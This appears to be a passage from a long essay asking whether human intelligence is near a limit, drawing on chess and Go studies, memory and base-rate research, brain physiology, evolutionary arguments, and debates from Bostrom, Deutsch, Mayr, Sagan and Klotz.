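People seem to do this largely by eye. One rule of thumb is to always go to the nearest point not yet visited. MacGregor notes in a later article that this rule gives worse routes than people find and often makes the route cross itself, which people's routes rarely do. Avoiding crossings is sensible because a route that crosses itself on a flat map can always be shortened by removing the crossing. In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, which used problems of 10 to 120 points, the time people took grew roughly in proportion to the number of points, although the number of possible routes grows far faster.

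People would presumably do much worse if they were given the same problem as a table of distances. Machines can do much better than people. In 2006, mathematicians used computers to find a route through 85,900 points and prove that it was the shortest possible.

### Memory and base rates

Working memory holds the information a person is using at the moment, such as a phone number they are about to dial. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that it has room for about seven items. Nelson Cowan later revised this to about four *chunks*, or meaningful groups. Someone who recognizes 911 as the American emergency number and 007 as James Bond's number can hold 911007 as two chunks instead of six digits.

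The number of items people can recall varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites experiments in which people could recall about eight digits, nearly six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. Psychologists still disagree about what to count, but that hardly matters here. If the task is to repeat a list, the best possible performance is to repeat all of it, however long it is, and a person with pencil and paper can do that.

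Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, put the limit of working memory at three or four items or well-learned chunks, and ask how people manage such complex reasoning within it. Chunking must be part of the answer, but it works best with familiar material, so someone who has to compare ten unfamiliar options on ten criteria will need to write things down.

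People can also make mistakes when they have very little to remember. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely it is that somebody who tests positive for a disease has it, if nothing else is known about them. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people.

Suppose 1,000 people are tested. One has the disease and, assuming the test never misses a case, tests positive. Of the 999 healthy people, 5%, or about 50, also test positive. So only one of the about 51 people who test positive is ill, a chance of about 2%. Eleven of the 60 people asked gave this answer. The most common answer, given by 27 of them, was 95%. Those 27 seem to have ignored the *base rate*, which is how common the disease is.

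The best possible answer here can be calculated with arithmetic, but 27 of these 60 highly educated people were off by a factor of nearly fifty on a question from their own profession.

### Chess endgames

Chess is too large for exhaustive search, but computers have solved every position with up to seven pieces on the board, about 424 trillion positions. They start from the checkmates and work backwards. A position where White can give checkmate on the next move is a win for White, and so is one where every move by Black leads to such a position. Any position this process never reaches is a draw. The resulting table, or *tablebase*, gives the outcome of each position with perfect play by both sides.

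Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, compared human chess moves with a six-piece tablebase. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They had 880,000 positions from tournament games between the world's strongest players and 24.6 million from online amateur games. Among the amateur games, they concentrated on those in which each player had three minutes.

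The blunder rate depended heavily on the *blunder potential*, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If we call this share *b*, the simple formula

blunder rate = *b* / (*c* − (*c* − 1) × *b*)

fits the results quite well. Here *c* is how many times likelier a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. It is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players, and it would be 1 for somebody who moved at random. These are the rates that the formula gives:

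| Blunder potential | Random player | Online amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 38% | 8% |

The best players are far better than chance, but in dangerous positions they still throw away a win or a draw about once in twelve moves. In a few common positions, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones.

Tablebases also corrected what experts believed. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz argued that a player with only a knight could hold a draw against two bishops. More than a century later, computers showed that the bishops generally win, although it can take 66 moves just to capture the knight. Players had known since the eighteenth century that a queen beats a rook, but they underestimated how hard the win is. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne played the queen against a program that defended perfectly with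 a tablebase. He could have won the rook or given checkmate within 31 moves, but failed to do so in the 50 the rules allow. After studying the ending, he played again and captured the rook on the 50th move.

### What experts knew about the gap

Nobody knows what perfect play is for a full game of chess or Go. But if a program easily beats people, they are at least as far from perfect play as they are from the program.

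Chess players have Elo ratings, which are calculated from their results against each other. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 0.91 per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. The highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, while the best computer programs are rated around 3,600 on separate lists. If the two scales are comparable, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about 1.6 in 100 games against the best program, or roughly three draws and 97 losses. The scales may not match well, because programs get their ratings mostly by playing each other, but no one seriously doubts that the gap is large.

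An Elo rating, like an IQ, compares people with each other, so players could not have discovered from their own ratings how far even the best of them was from the best possible play.

Before his match against DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016, the Go champion Lee Sedol predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1. He had misjudged the program, which is not quite the same as misjudging his own play. However, he said afterwards that its moves made him wonder whether those he had known were right.

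Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to rate 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each move, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move it would have chosen. If these were 47% and 50%, for example, the human move scored 97 out of 100.

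The quality of professional Go play hardly changed in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points on average, which is small, but a player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. Novel moves, meaning the move in each game that first departed from every earlier game in the data, improved by 1.1 points. They had been about 0.6 points worse than other moves before the superhuman programs, but were only about 0.1 points worse afterwards.

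Memorising the programs' moves does not seem to explain all of the players' improvement, because the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by move 21 nearly every game had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. The University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes a separate study of nearly 750,000 moves, which also found that professionals made better decisions when they followed strategies suggested by a program.

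KataGo is not perfect either. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a version of it using a strategy another program had discovered. Some of the improvement that Shin and colleagues measured may also be people adopting the programs' preferences. But programs with those preferences beat professionals nearly every time, so the preferences must mostly be good.

Professionals studied the game full time and competed for large prizes, yet they did not improve for 66 years. They then improved within a few years of seeing better play, which suggests they had been at something more like a local optimum, though an observer could reasonably have concluded that they were near the limit. Their brains were presumably no different, so part of what they had lacked was knowledge.

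People sometimes come close to playing a game perfectly. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that draughts is a draw if both sides play perfectly. In 1992, the champion Marion Tinsley played 39 games against Schaeffer's program and lost only two. The program could not yet play perfectly, but Tinsley was probably close to perfect.

### Whether the errors are really errors

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that many supposed errors are sensible in the environments people live in. He says psychologists often give information in an unnatural form, such as percentages, when people normally learn how common things are by meeting cases one at a time. In 1995 Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students 15 problems like the one about the disease. The students reasoned correctly 16% of the time when the information came as percentages, and 46% of the time when it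 came as counts, such as "10 out of every 1,000 women".

Real patients also differ from those in the puzzle, because doctors usually test people who have symptoms. If half the people tested have the disease, then every 1,000 tests give 500 true positives and 25 false ones, so the chance that a positive result is right is 500/525, or 95%. That was the most common answer at Harvard, and although it was wrong for the puzzle, it might be about right for many hospital patients.

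Gigerenzer also thinks ignoring information can help. He and Daniel Goldstein asked American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About two-thirds of the Americans answered correctly, compared with all of the Germans. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio and guessed that the city they recognised was larger, which is a good rule because people tend to hear about large cities.

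Chess offers similar cases. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compares players with a program of about their own strength, and finds that departing from the program's choices can lead to better results. A tablebase gives the result against a perfect opponent, but human opponents make mistakes. A rook and bishop against a rook is usually a draw in theory, yet the grandmaster Keith Arkell reportedly won it 27 times out of 27. Agreeing to a draw each time would not have counted as a blunder under Anderson and colleagues' definition, but he would have scored 13.5 points instead of 27.

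Gigerenzer is right that a wrong answer in a laboratory doesn't show that people reason badly in general. But his results give less support to the view that nothing could do better than people. Even with counts, the students went wrong more than half the time, while a program that applies the formula gets the right answer in either form. The Germans did well for people who knew little about American cities, but anyone with an almanac would do at least as well on every such question. As with sight and touch, people can make good use of what they have, and something with more knowledge or memory would still beat them. Arkell's opponents also turned 27 theoretical draws into losses, if all of those endings were drawn to begin with.

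### What the ratings add up to

Another objection is that humans chose all these tasks, so we can't treat them as a fair sample. Psychologists who study biases look for questions that people get wrong, while people who invent games want them to be difficult but playable. The best possible performance on a given task, such as finding the shortest route, still doesn't depend on who chose the task.

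We can compare humans with the best possible performance only on tasks where the optimum is known, which skews the sample further. We usually know the optimum because somebody has calculated it, often with a computer, so a machine can match or beat people on those tasks almost by definition. Looking only at such tasks would probably lead us to underrate humans, because it would leave out everything that nobody knows how to calculate.

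We also can't combine the ratings into a general grade without weighting the tasks. People may generally do well when they can rely on their senses and badly when they have to keep track of many possibilities or work with unfamiliar numbers, but a handful of tasks can only suggest this.

The argument's conclusion is right about intelligence as a whole, because we have no overall grade for humans, but wrong about many particular abilities. We know that something could be better than us at remembering lists, reasoning from base rates and playing chess, and that nothing with our eyes and hands could be much better at judging the height of a bar. Nobody has calculated an optimum for most of what people care about, such as bringing up a child or settling a dispute. Experts who feel that there is little left to learn about these things may be wrong. Professional Go players could have felt the same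 in 2015, the year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

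## Whether evolution left human intelligence near a limit

Human brains reached roughly their present size about 300,000 years ago and have not grown since. Human intelligence could be at a limit, or brains could be only at a local optimum. Professional Go play also stopped improving for decades, even though it had not reached a limit. Biologists know a fair amount about what constrains brains, and most of it fits a local optimum better than a limit.

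### What a better brain would cost

In a 2011 Scientific American article, *The Limits of Intelligence*, the science journalist Douglas Fox reviewed the physical constraints. The most obvious one is energy. An adult's brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's resting energy. A newborn's uses about 65%. Most of the brain's energy goes to sending signals. William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated in 2021 that communication in the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, takes 35 times as much energy as computation. For a forager, a brain that uses more energy means more hours spent looking for food, or less energy for muscles and children.

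A built system also needs energy, but it doesn't have to get it by foraging. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. People can decide to pay for that electricity even if the return is poor.

Larger brains are also harder to wire. A cow's brain is more than a hundred times as heavy as a mouse's, yet cows don't seem any cleverer. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons that lie further apart, so signals take longer to travel along the axons, the fibres that connect them. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and increases signal speed by only about 40%. Doubling the speed requires an axon about four times as wide, which uses four times the energy and takes up sixteen times the space. If the fibres connecting the two halves of the brain thickened enough to offset the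 delays caused by growth, they would push the halves apart and increase the distance signals have to travel. Large brains therefore have relatively few long connections, and neurons with similar functions are grouped close together.

Primates avoid part of this problem. The neuroscientist Jon Kaas and his colleagues found in 2007 that most primate neurons hardly get larger as brain size increases, so they stay densely packed. Fox gives the human brain 100 billion neurons in 1.4 kilograms (later counts put the number nearer 86 billion). A rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. A biologist who had studied only rodents might have mistaken this limit for a general one and concluded that no animal of our size could have a brain like ours.

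Neuron counts don't settle which species is most intelligent, either. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Fox that the best predictors of intelligence across species are how many neurons the cortex has and how fast they work. Researchers later counted about 37 billion in the cortex of a pilot whale, roughly twice as many as in a human's. Whale neurons are further apart, which should make them slower, but nobody knows how to weigh number against speed, or exactly how intelligent pilot whales are.

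Distance also delays signals between machines, but much less than in the brain. A signal travelling at 10 metres a second takes 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels about 3,000 kilometres, so machines a continent apart can exchange messages about as quickly as the two sides of a brain.

Making neurons smaller would shorten the wiring, but small neurons are noisy. An axon produces its signal by opening tiny valves called ion channels, and heat alone can open or close one. Neurons reduce the effect of these errors by combining the output of many channels. If three independent parts are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority of them is wrong only 2.8% of the time. A thinner axon has room for fewer channels. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that in axons 150 to 200 nanometres across, one channel opening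 by accident can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.

This is the best evidence of a true limit in Fox's article, but it is a limit on axons that use ion channels. Computer chips have a similar problem, and Fox warned that one boron atom more or less would change how a transistor of about 10 nanometres behaves. Chipmakers have since avoided much of this by switching to fin-shaped transistors, which need little or no boron in the part where current is switched on and off. Computers can also store extra digits that let them detect and correct errors. Noise will eventually stop transistors from shrinking, but engineers can then try other materials, whereas neurons are limited to materials that cells can make.

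The constraint on brain size that people mention most is that a baby's head has to fit through the pelvis of a mother who walks upright. In 2012 the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and her colleagues argued that pregnancy ends mainly because the mother can't supply the energy a larger fetus would need. Neither constraint applies to a machine. A bigger head also may not have gained us much. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, so volume accounts for only about 6% of the differences in IQ between people.

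Laughlin doubts that brains face a hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead. Roth has a more general reason for thinking that little room is left for improvement. Honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains, but the circuits they use for vision, smell and navigation have the same basic arrangement, which suggests that evolution has found a mature solution. Roth's evidence suggests that brains are near the best arrangement of neurons, but there could still be much better arrangements of something else. Similarly, insects, birds and bats evolved flapping flight separately, which shows that flapping is a good way for an animal with muscles to fly, even though a jet is faster.

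### If it is so good, why did it not evolve?

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) offers a test for any proposed improvement to human biology. If the change would be so beneficial, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" Bostrom and Sandberg think this question often has a good answer, but if we can't find one, we should suspect that the change has a drawback we haven't noticed. An updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), sorts the good answers into three kinds, which are also reasons evolution may stop well short of the best possible mind.

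One answer is that circumstances have changed. A drug that gave us more mental energy but made us burn more calories would have been dangerous when food was scarce, but many people would now welcome it. This answer is weaker for stimulants that let us sleep less. Sleep does more than save energy, and since nobody fully understands what else it does, we can't tell whether losing some of it would harm us.

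Another answer is that evolution selected for leaving more surviving offspring rather than for the abilities we want, and a talent for mathematics may never have helped much with that. Selection can even work against traits we value. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that gene variants associated with more schooling had become slightly rarer among Icelanders over most of the twentieth century, because people who carried them had fewer children. Schooling is not the same as intelligence, but the example shows that a trait we value need not help people have more children.

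The remaining answer is that evolution could not get there. No animal has grown a silicon chip, even though one might be useful. Evolution can also get stuck when every small step toward an improvement makes things worse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that this may be why we still have an appendix. We might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so there may be no gradual way to lose it. An engineer can avoid this problem by making several changes at once.

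Even when every step helps, evolution takes time. Suppose that each copy of a gene raises its carriers' fitness by 0.1%. The ratio of this gene to its rival then grows by 0.1% a generation. For the gene to go from one copy in 10,000 to half of all copies takes

ln(10,000) / 0.001 ≈ 9,200 generations

or about 230,000 years in humans. Bostrom and colleagues give the same figure but describe the mutation as recessive, meaning that it helps only people with two copies. That would take around ten million generations, because hardly anyone has two copies at first.

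Bostrom and Sandberg warn against explaining the limits of human intelligence by a tool evolution lacked if evolution could have achieved the same thing another way. Evolution had no silicon, for example, but it could have given us more neurons, so we still have to explain why it didn't. The food a larger brain needs, the difficulty of giving birth to larger-headed babies, and too little time to evolve are all plausible explanations.

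### Whether human-level intelligence is a trade-off

This test gives some support to Cegłowski's suggestion that human-level intelligence may be a trade-off. In his talk, published on Idle Words, he imagines that anything much smarter than us might be "crippled by existential despair" or do nothing but contemplate. One possible reason we did not evolve to be smarter is that smarter people did worse.

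But the known drawbacks of a larger brain could have had this effect without any despair. A larger brain needs more food, makes birth harder and probably means a longer childhood. A built system would not face these drawbacks in the same form, so the trade-off could be real for us without being evidence of a limit on machines.

If intelligence itself led to despair, we would expect very intelligent people to show signs of it. In 2022, Camille Williams and colleagues looked for such signs among the volunteers of UK Biobank, a large medical study. People with the highest scores on mental tests were no more likely to have been depressed than people with average scores, and were less likely to suffer from anxiety. The evidence we have therefore goes against the suggestion, though volunteers tend to be healthier than other people, and a result about clever humans may not extend to something much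 cleverer.

Being unable to think better is also different from not caring to use the ability. A mind that understood more than any human and despaired as a result would still be more intelligent than we are. Cegłowski makes a related point about his roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who mostly lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. His example is perhaps a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would conquer the galaxy, but not a reason to doubt that one could exist. Companies would also be unlikely to keep a system that only contemplated, and would presumably train it differently or start again.

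### The least intelligent species that could start a civilisation

Bostrom thinks human intelligence is much nearer the bottom of the possible range than the top. He writes in *Superintelligence* that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted on organism.earth). He says we filled this niche because we got there first, not because we were ideally suited to it.

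The reasoning seems to be that starting a civilisation takes some minimum of intelligence, and that evolution raises intelligence slowly, so a species that reaches the minimum takes a long time to get far beyond it. If civilisation begins quickly once a species reaches the minimum, that species will still be close to it.

Evolution has been slow compared with history. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, or roughly 480 generations. In that time, the gene with the 0.1% advantage would have spread only from 1 copy in 10,000 to about 1.6 in 10,000. Stronger selection can work faster, but the people who run modern cities probably have much the same brains as the first farmers.

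Civilisation may not have begun quickly once people were able to start one. People had brains of about the modern size for nearly 290,000 years before anyone farmed. Several groups then took up farming independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that the climate had previously been too dry and changeable for farming. If so, our ancestors may have been intelligent enough long before they began to farm. They also had to accumulate a great deal of knowledge first. The minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation may also differ between species. A species without hands might become far more intelligent than us before it managed to build anything.

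Bostrom's description of humans as the "stupidest possible" species capable of starting a technological civilisation is too strong, but it seems right that civilisation only required people to be intelligent enough, not as intelligent as possible. This doesn't tell us how much higher intelligence could go, because the level needed for civilisation isn't evidence of where the upper limit lies.

The evolution of the brain gives some evidence that intelligence could exceed the human level. According to *Superintelligence FAQ*, evolving from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees took about fifty million years and major changes to the brain, but evolving from chimpanzees to humans took only about five million years and very minor changes. Getting from an average person to Einstein took no further evolution. If a small change to the brain made such a difference between chimpanzees and humans,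 another small change might make a similar difference.

The quick step from chimpanzees to humans is weaker evidence than it looks. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that any observers will find that intelligent life arose on their planet, however unlikely it was. The step from chimpanzees might have taken extraordinary luck, and we would still observe it. But luck of this kind doesn't explain Einstein, who shows that the ordinary human design, with ordinary variation, can do much better than it usually does.

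Genetics suggests that human intelligence could be higher still. *SRG 4*, another post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his view that genetic technologies might produce a population whose *average* member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Suppose, to simplify greatly, that 10,000 genes each come in a helpful and an unhelpful version, that all have equal effects, and that everyone has a one-half chance of getting each helpful version. The average person then has 5,000 helpful versions, with a standard deviation of 50, and someone with 5,100 has an IQ of 130. Someone with 5,500, still only 55% of the helpful versions, would be ten standard deviations above the mean, while probably none of the roughly 117 billion people ever born would have reached seven.

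Nobody knows whether the effects would keep adding up so far from the average, but in farm animals they have done so to a surprising extent. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised a breed of chicken from 1957 and another from 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks, the older breed weighed 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2. But fast-growing chickens often have leg and heart problems, the sort of hidden harm that Bostrom and Sandberg's test is meant to catch, and breeding for intelligence might cause hidden harm too. Even so, chickens in 1957 were clearly not near their maximum possible size, and there is little reason to assume that human intelligence is near its limit.

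### Whether language brought a ceiling with it

Two writers accept that humans crossed a threshold but think nothing lies beyond it. One of them, James Miles, argues from evolution in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, a 2024 article in the magazine *Philosophy Now*. He starts from the biologist John Maynard Smith's list of eight major transitions in the history of life, the last of which is human language.

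Miles argues that intelligence has two limits. The first is that clever animals are good at cheating each other, which keeps their groups small and the intelligence of most species fairly low. Humans got past this limit through language and complex brains, because shared ideas can hold together groups of thousands or millions. The second is that once culture holds groups together, natural selection has nothing left to act on, so it can't make anyone smarter. Miles concludes that human-type intelligence is as smart as the universe can ever get, and that aliens would also have an average IQ of about 100.

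Natural selection has not stopped. It acts whenever inherited differences affect how many children people have, and culture can cause them to do so. For example, the ability to digest milk in adulthood spread after people began keeping dairy animals, and about a third of the world's adults now have it. The Icelandic study suggests that selection also still acts on traits connected with learning. Aliens would have an average IQ of 100 on any test normed to their own population, regardless of how intelligent they were.

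Even if selection had stopped, that would support Bostrom rather than Miles. Brains would have stopped improving when they became good enough for civilisation, which is why Bostrom expects us to be near the minimum intelligence it requires. Stopping there would not show that brains had reached a limit. Miles says at one point that we are the smartest beings the universe can get to "naturally", which excludes built systems from his claim.

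### What people can understand in principle

The physicist David Deutsch argues for a different kind of ceiling in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the main passages of which are quoted in a forum discussion, *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that this "cannot be so". He argues that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something that automation could never supply, Deutsch thinks Rees is claiming that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

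The second half of this reply doesn't rule out explanations that another mind could grasp but humans couldn't. To rule them out, Deutsch has to assume that humans can understand every explanation, which is what he wants to show. Humans' inability to understand an explanation wouldn't make it supernatural, any more than chimpanzees' inability to understand quantum theory makes that theory supernatural.

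One way to fill the gap is to argue that a person with a pencil, given enough time and paper, can run any program a universal computer can, and so could work through every step that a superior mind would take. Commenters in the discussion object that a person can carry out steps without understanding them. One writes that he could have learned the rules for manipulating logical symbols in kindergarten, but would have had no idea what they were for. Working by hand would also take about 32 million years to simulate one second of human thought, assuming one operation a second and a common estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second.

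Deutsch does not simply equate computing with explaining. He allows that there could be separate levels of universality, but he knows of no good argument for them and "tentatively" assumes that humans reached them all at once. He may be right. People have understood many things their ancestors never needed to understand, and nobody can give an example of an explanation too deep for any human. But we wouldn't understand such an example, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that there are none.

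An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Deutsch whether *all* humans can explain whatever the smartest ones can. The interviewer mentioned a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy, where people may be unable to add up a bank deposit slip. Could these adults have invented the theory of quantum computing? One could answer that they lack knowledge or interest rather than the right kind of brain. If so, people who are able to explain everything may still never explain very much.

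Even if Deutsch is right, the limit he describes is on what we can understand, not on how well we can think. He expects a true AI to be a universal explainer too, so it would have no advantage over us in principle, but it could still be much faster and more reliable and have far more memory.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act at a speed of only about 10 bits a second. A good typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character of ordinary English carries about one bit of information. Computers routinely exchange billions of bits a second. The human rate limits how much anyone can read, write or compare in a lifetime, though it doesn't measure the quality of a thought.

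Writing things down only partly makes up for a poor memory, because we have to find the right page and can still hold only a few things in mind at once. Reliability matters most in long chains of reasoning. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a mistake. With 99.99% accuracy, the chance is about 90%. People can check their work and ask others to check it, which is how mathematicians manage long proofs, but checking takes more time. If a problem would take a person 500 years and a machine an afternoon, both can solve it in Deutsch's sense, but the person wouldn't live long enough to finish.

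## Whether high intelligence shortens a species' life

Human intelligence could also be a dead end by leading humans to destroy themselves. People who hold this view often trace it to the biologist Ernst Mayr, who debated the astronomer Carl Sagan in 1995 about whether to listen for radio signals from other civilisations.

### One species in 50 billion

The Planetary Society, which Sagan had co-founded, reprinted the exchange as *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*. Mayr thought that life might well exist elsewhere but that high intelligence was extremely unlikely. Assuming that 30 million species are alive today and that a species lasts about 100,000 years on average, he estimated that perhaps 50 billion species had existed since life began, only one of which had founded a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, have evolved independently scores of times. Mayr could think of only two reasons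 why high intelligence had evolved just once: either natural selection does not favour it, or it is extraordinarily difficult to acquire.

Sagan had remarked that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr replied that life on Earth refutes this, because bacteria, fungi and plants never became smart. Sagan answered that some single-celled organisms did become smart, since they are our ancestors. He also argued that Mayr could not "have it both ways", because if we can generalise from Earth, we should expect similar planets to produce a technological species with billions of years to spare, and if we can't, we can't apply the figure of one in 50 billion to other planets.

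Mayr and Sagan disagree less than they seem to, because Mayr was counting species and Sagan was counting planets. If every new species has a one in 50 billion chance of founding a civilisation, a planet that produces 50 billion species has about a 63% chance of getting at least one civilisation. But Shulman and Bostrom's point about observers implies that Earth is poor evidence for either man's position.

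Sagan's qualifier "other things being equal" also matters, because brains use a lot of energy and a sponge that filters its food from seawater would gain little from having one. High intelligence could be useful in our way of life even if it would be a waste in most others.

Even if high intelligence is as rare as Mayr thought, its rarity doesn't show that it shortens a species' life. Mayr came closest to claiming that it does when he wrote that civilisations "inevitably are short-lived". He counted at least 20 in the last 10,000 years, but the human species survived the end of the Sumerian civilisation, for example. His argument about radio contact only required civilisations to be short-lived, because a civilisation that has collapsed can't answer a signal.

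### "A kind of lethal mutation"

Many writers credit Mayr with the claim that intelligence is a lethal mutation, but the wording is evidently the linguist Noam Chomsky's. Heinberg (2025), for example, says in *Are We Too Smart for Our Own Good?* that Mayr concluded late in life that intelligence may be a lethal mutation. The phrase does not occur in Mayr's debate with Sagan. Chomsky used it in 1999 without mentioning Mayr, when he asked in *Linguistic ruminations on lethal mutations* whether humans are "a kind of lethal mutation". In a 2010 talk, *Human intelligence and the environment*, he presented it as what Mayr "basically argued" against Sagan. His later essay *Prospects for Survival* summarises the debate and then adds, "In other words, what we call intelligence may be a lethal mutation." Mayr may have gone further elsewhere, perhaps in his 1994 essay *Does It Pay to Acquire High Intelligence?*,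 but Chomsky is describing the debate.

Chomsky also attributes to Mayr the claims that bacteria and beetles do well and that species become less successful as they become more intelligent, but neither claim is in the debate. He finds it ominous that the average species lasts 100,000 years, about as long as he thought modern humans had existed. Mayr only assumed this figure to estimate the number of species.

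Even if the figure were right, it would not mean that humans are due to die out. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) notes that a constant risk of extinction fits the fossil record of many groups well. If the risk is constant, an old species is no more likely to die out next year than a young one. If species also lasted 100,000 years on average, humans, at roughly 300,000 years old, would already be among the about 5% that survive that long.

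### Klotz's case

The philosophical paper *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) develops the argument much further. David Klotz first worries about letting humans set the standard. When people ask which species is most successful, they look at technology, culture and control over the environment. Intelligence produces all of these, so they predictably conclude that it is the key to success. Because Klotz regards "intelligent" as a thick concept, he thinks we can judge the value of intelligence only in particular situations, including evolutionary ones.

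He proposes *persistence*, how long a species or lineage lasts, as a more neutral measure. It applies to every form of life, and a species that has died out can't achieve anything more. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million, about 1,500 times as long. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that first filled the air with oxygen, are at least 2.7 billion years old. Greater intelligence did not protect animals from mass extinctions either. When an asteroid killed off most dinosaurs, the animals that survived tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and live in burrows or water. Mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards.

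Klotz then describes an "existential risk paradox", which is that general intelligence seems to be the only biological strategy that endangers the species that has it. Humans took about 290,000 years to invent farming but only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. Klotz doesn't think this was an accident, because the knowledge that lets a species control its environment also lets it do damage that it can't predict. He concludes that nobody has shown intelligence to be good for long-term survival, though he doesn't say that humans are doomed. He adds that even an AI system with the right goals might inherit the danger.

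One objection is that engineers could build intelligence without this flaw. Klotz replies that we don't know how to separate the benefits from the risks, since the same understanding of genetics can cure a disease or create one. Another objection is that understanding, art and morality are valuable whether or not they help us survive. Klotz partly agrees, but he doubts that they outweigh the danger and notes that people usually promote AI as a way to solve practical problems. A third objection is that evolution can't tell us what we ought to do. Klotz answers that he is disputing only the factual premise that intelligence is obviously a successful strategy.

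Klotz finds one objection most compelling, which is that intelligence might prevent extinction, since no other species can deflect an asteroid. He replies that no intelligent species has yet saved itself this way, that we also have to count the new dangers intelligence creates, and that humans seem to create dangers faster than they learn to control them.

### Species and lineages

Klotz's most striking figures compare one species with whole groups of species. None of the four living species of horseshoe crab is 450 million years old, which is the age of the group. Humans belong to old groups too, such as the mammals, which are more than 200 million years old. As Sagan reminded Mayr, all living things have equally old ancestors if we go back far enough. We call horseshoe crabs ancient because their bodies have changed so little, so the 450 million years measure how long they have kept the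 same design. Our own ancestors survived that whole period by evolving different bodies.

Comparing *Homo sapiens* with other species would be fairer. In *Q&A*, an article on extinction, May (2012) gives average species lifetimes of about 11 million years for invertebrates and 1 million for mammals. Other estimates for mammals are somewhat higher. *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* gives about 2.3 million years for those in North America, based on more than 3,000 fossil species. Our relative *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.6 million years, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*.

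Humans are a young species by these standards, but they are not extinct, so their total lifespan is unknown. If mammal species last a million years on average and their risk of extinction is constant, about 74% of them survive for at least 300,000 years, roughly the current age of the human species. Reaching that age is therefore not evidence that intelligence helps or harms a species.

The average species lifetimes estimated from fossils may be too high, because widespread species that last a long time leave more fossils. Mayr thought such species were exceptional, so he assumed a much shorter lifetime for a typical species. If he was right, the human record looks better by comparison.

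### How large the danger is

Klotz may also be wrong that intelligence is the only trait that endangers the species that have it. May lists the oxygen that early life released among the causes of past extinctions. Robert Kopp and colleagues argued in 2005 that this oxygen froze most of the planet by destroying the methane that had kept it warm. If so, the cyanobacteria, one of Klotz's best examples of a safe strategy, nearly killed themselves. Reindeer did something similar on a smaller scale on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, where the US Coast Guard put 29 of them in 1944. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had eaten most of the lichen they needed in winter. Three years later only 42 were left. May thinks humans differ in that we understand what we are doing and could stop, though he sees few signs that we will.

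Still, a nuclear war might endanger our whole species in an afternoon, and reindeer can't do anything comparable. To know whether intelligence shortens a species' life, we'd need to know how often intelligent species destroy themselves, but we have seen only one such species, and it hasn't died out.

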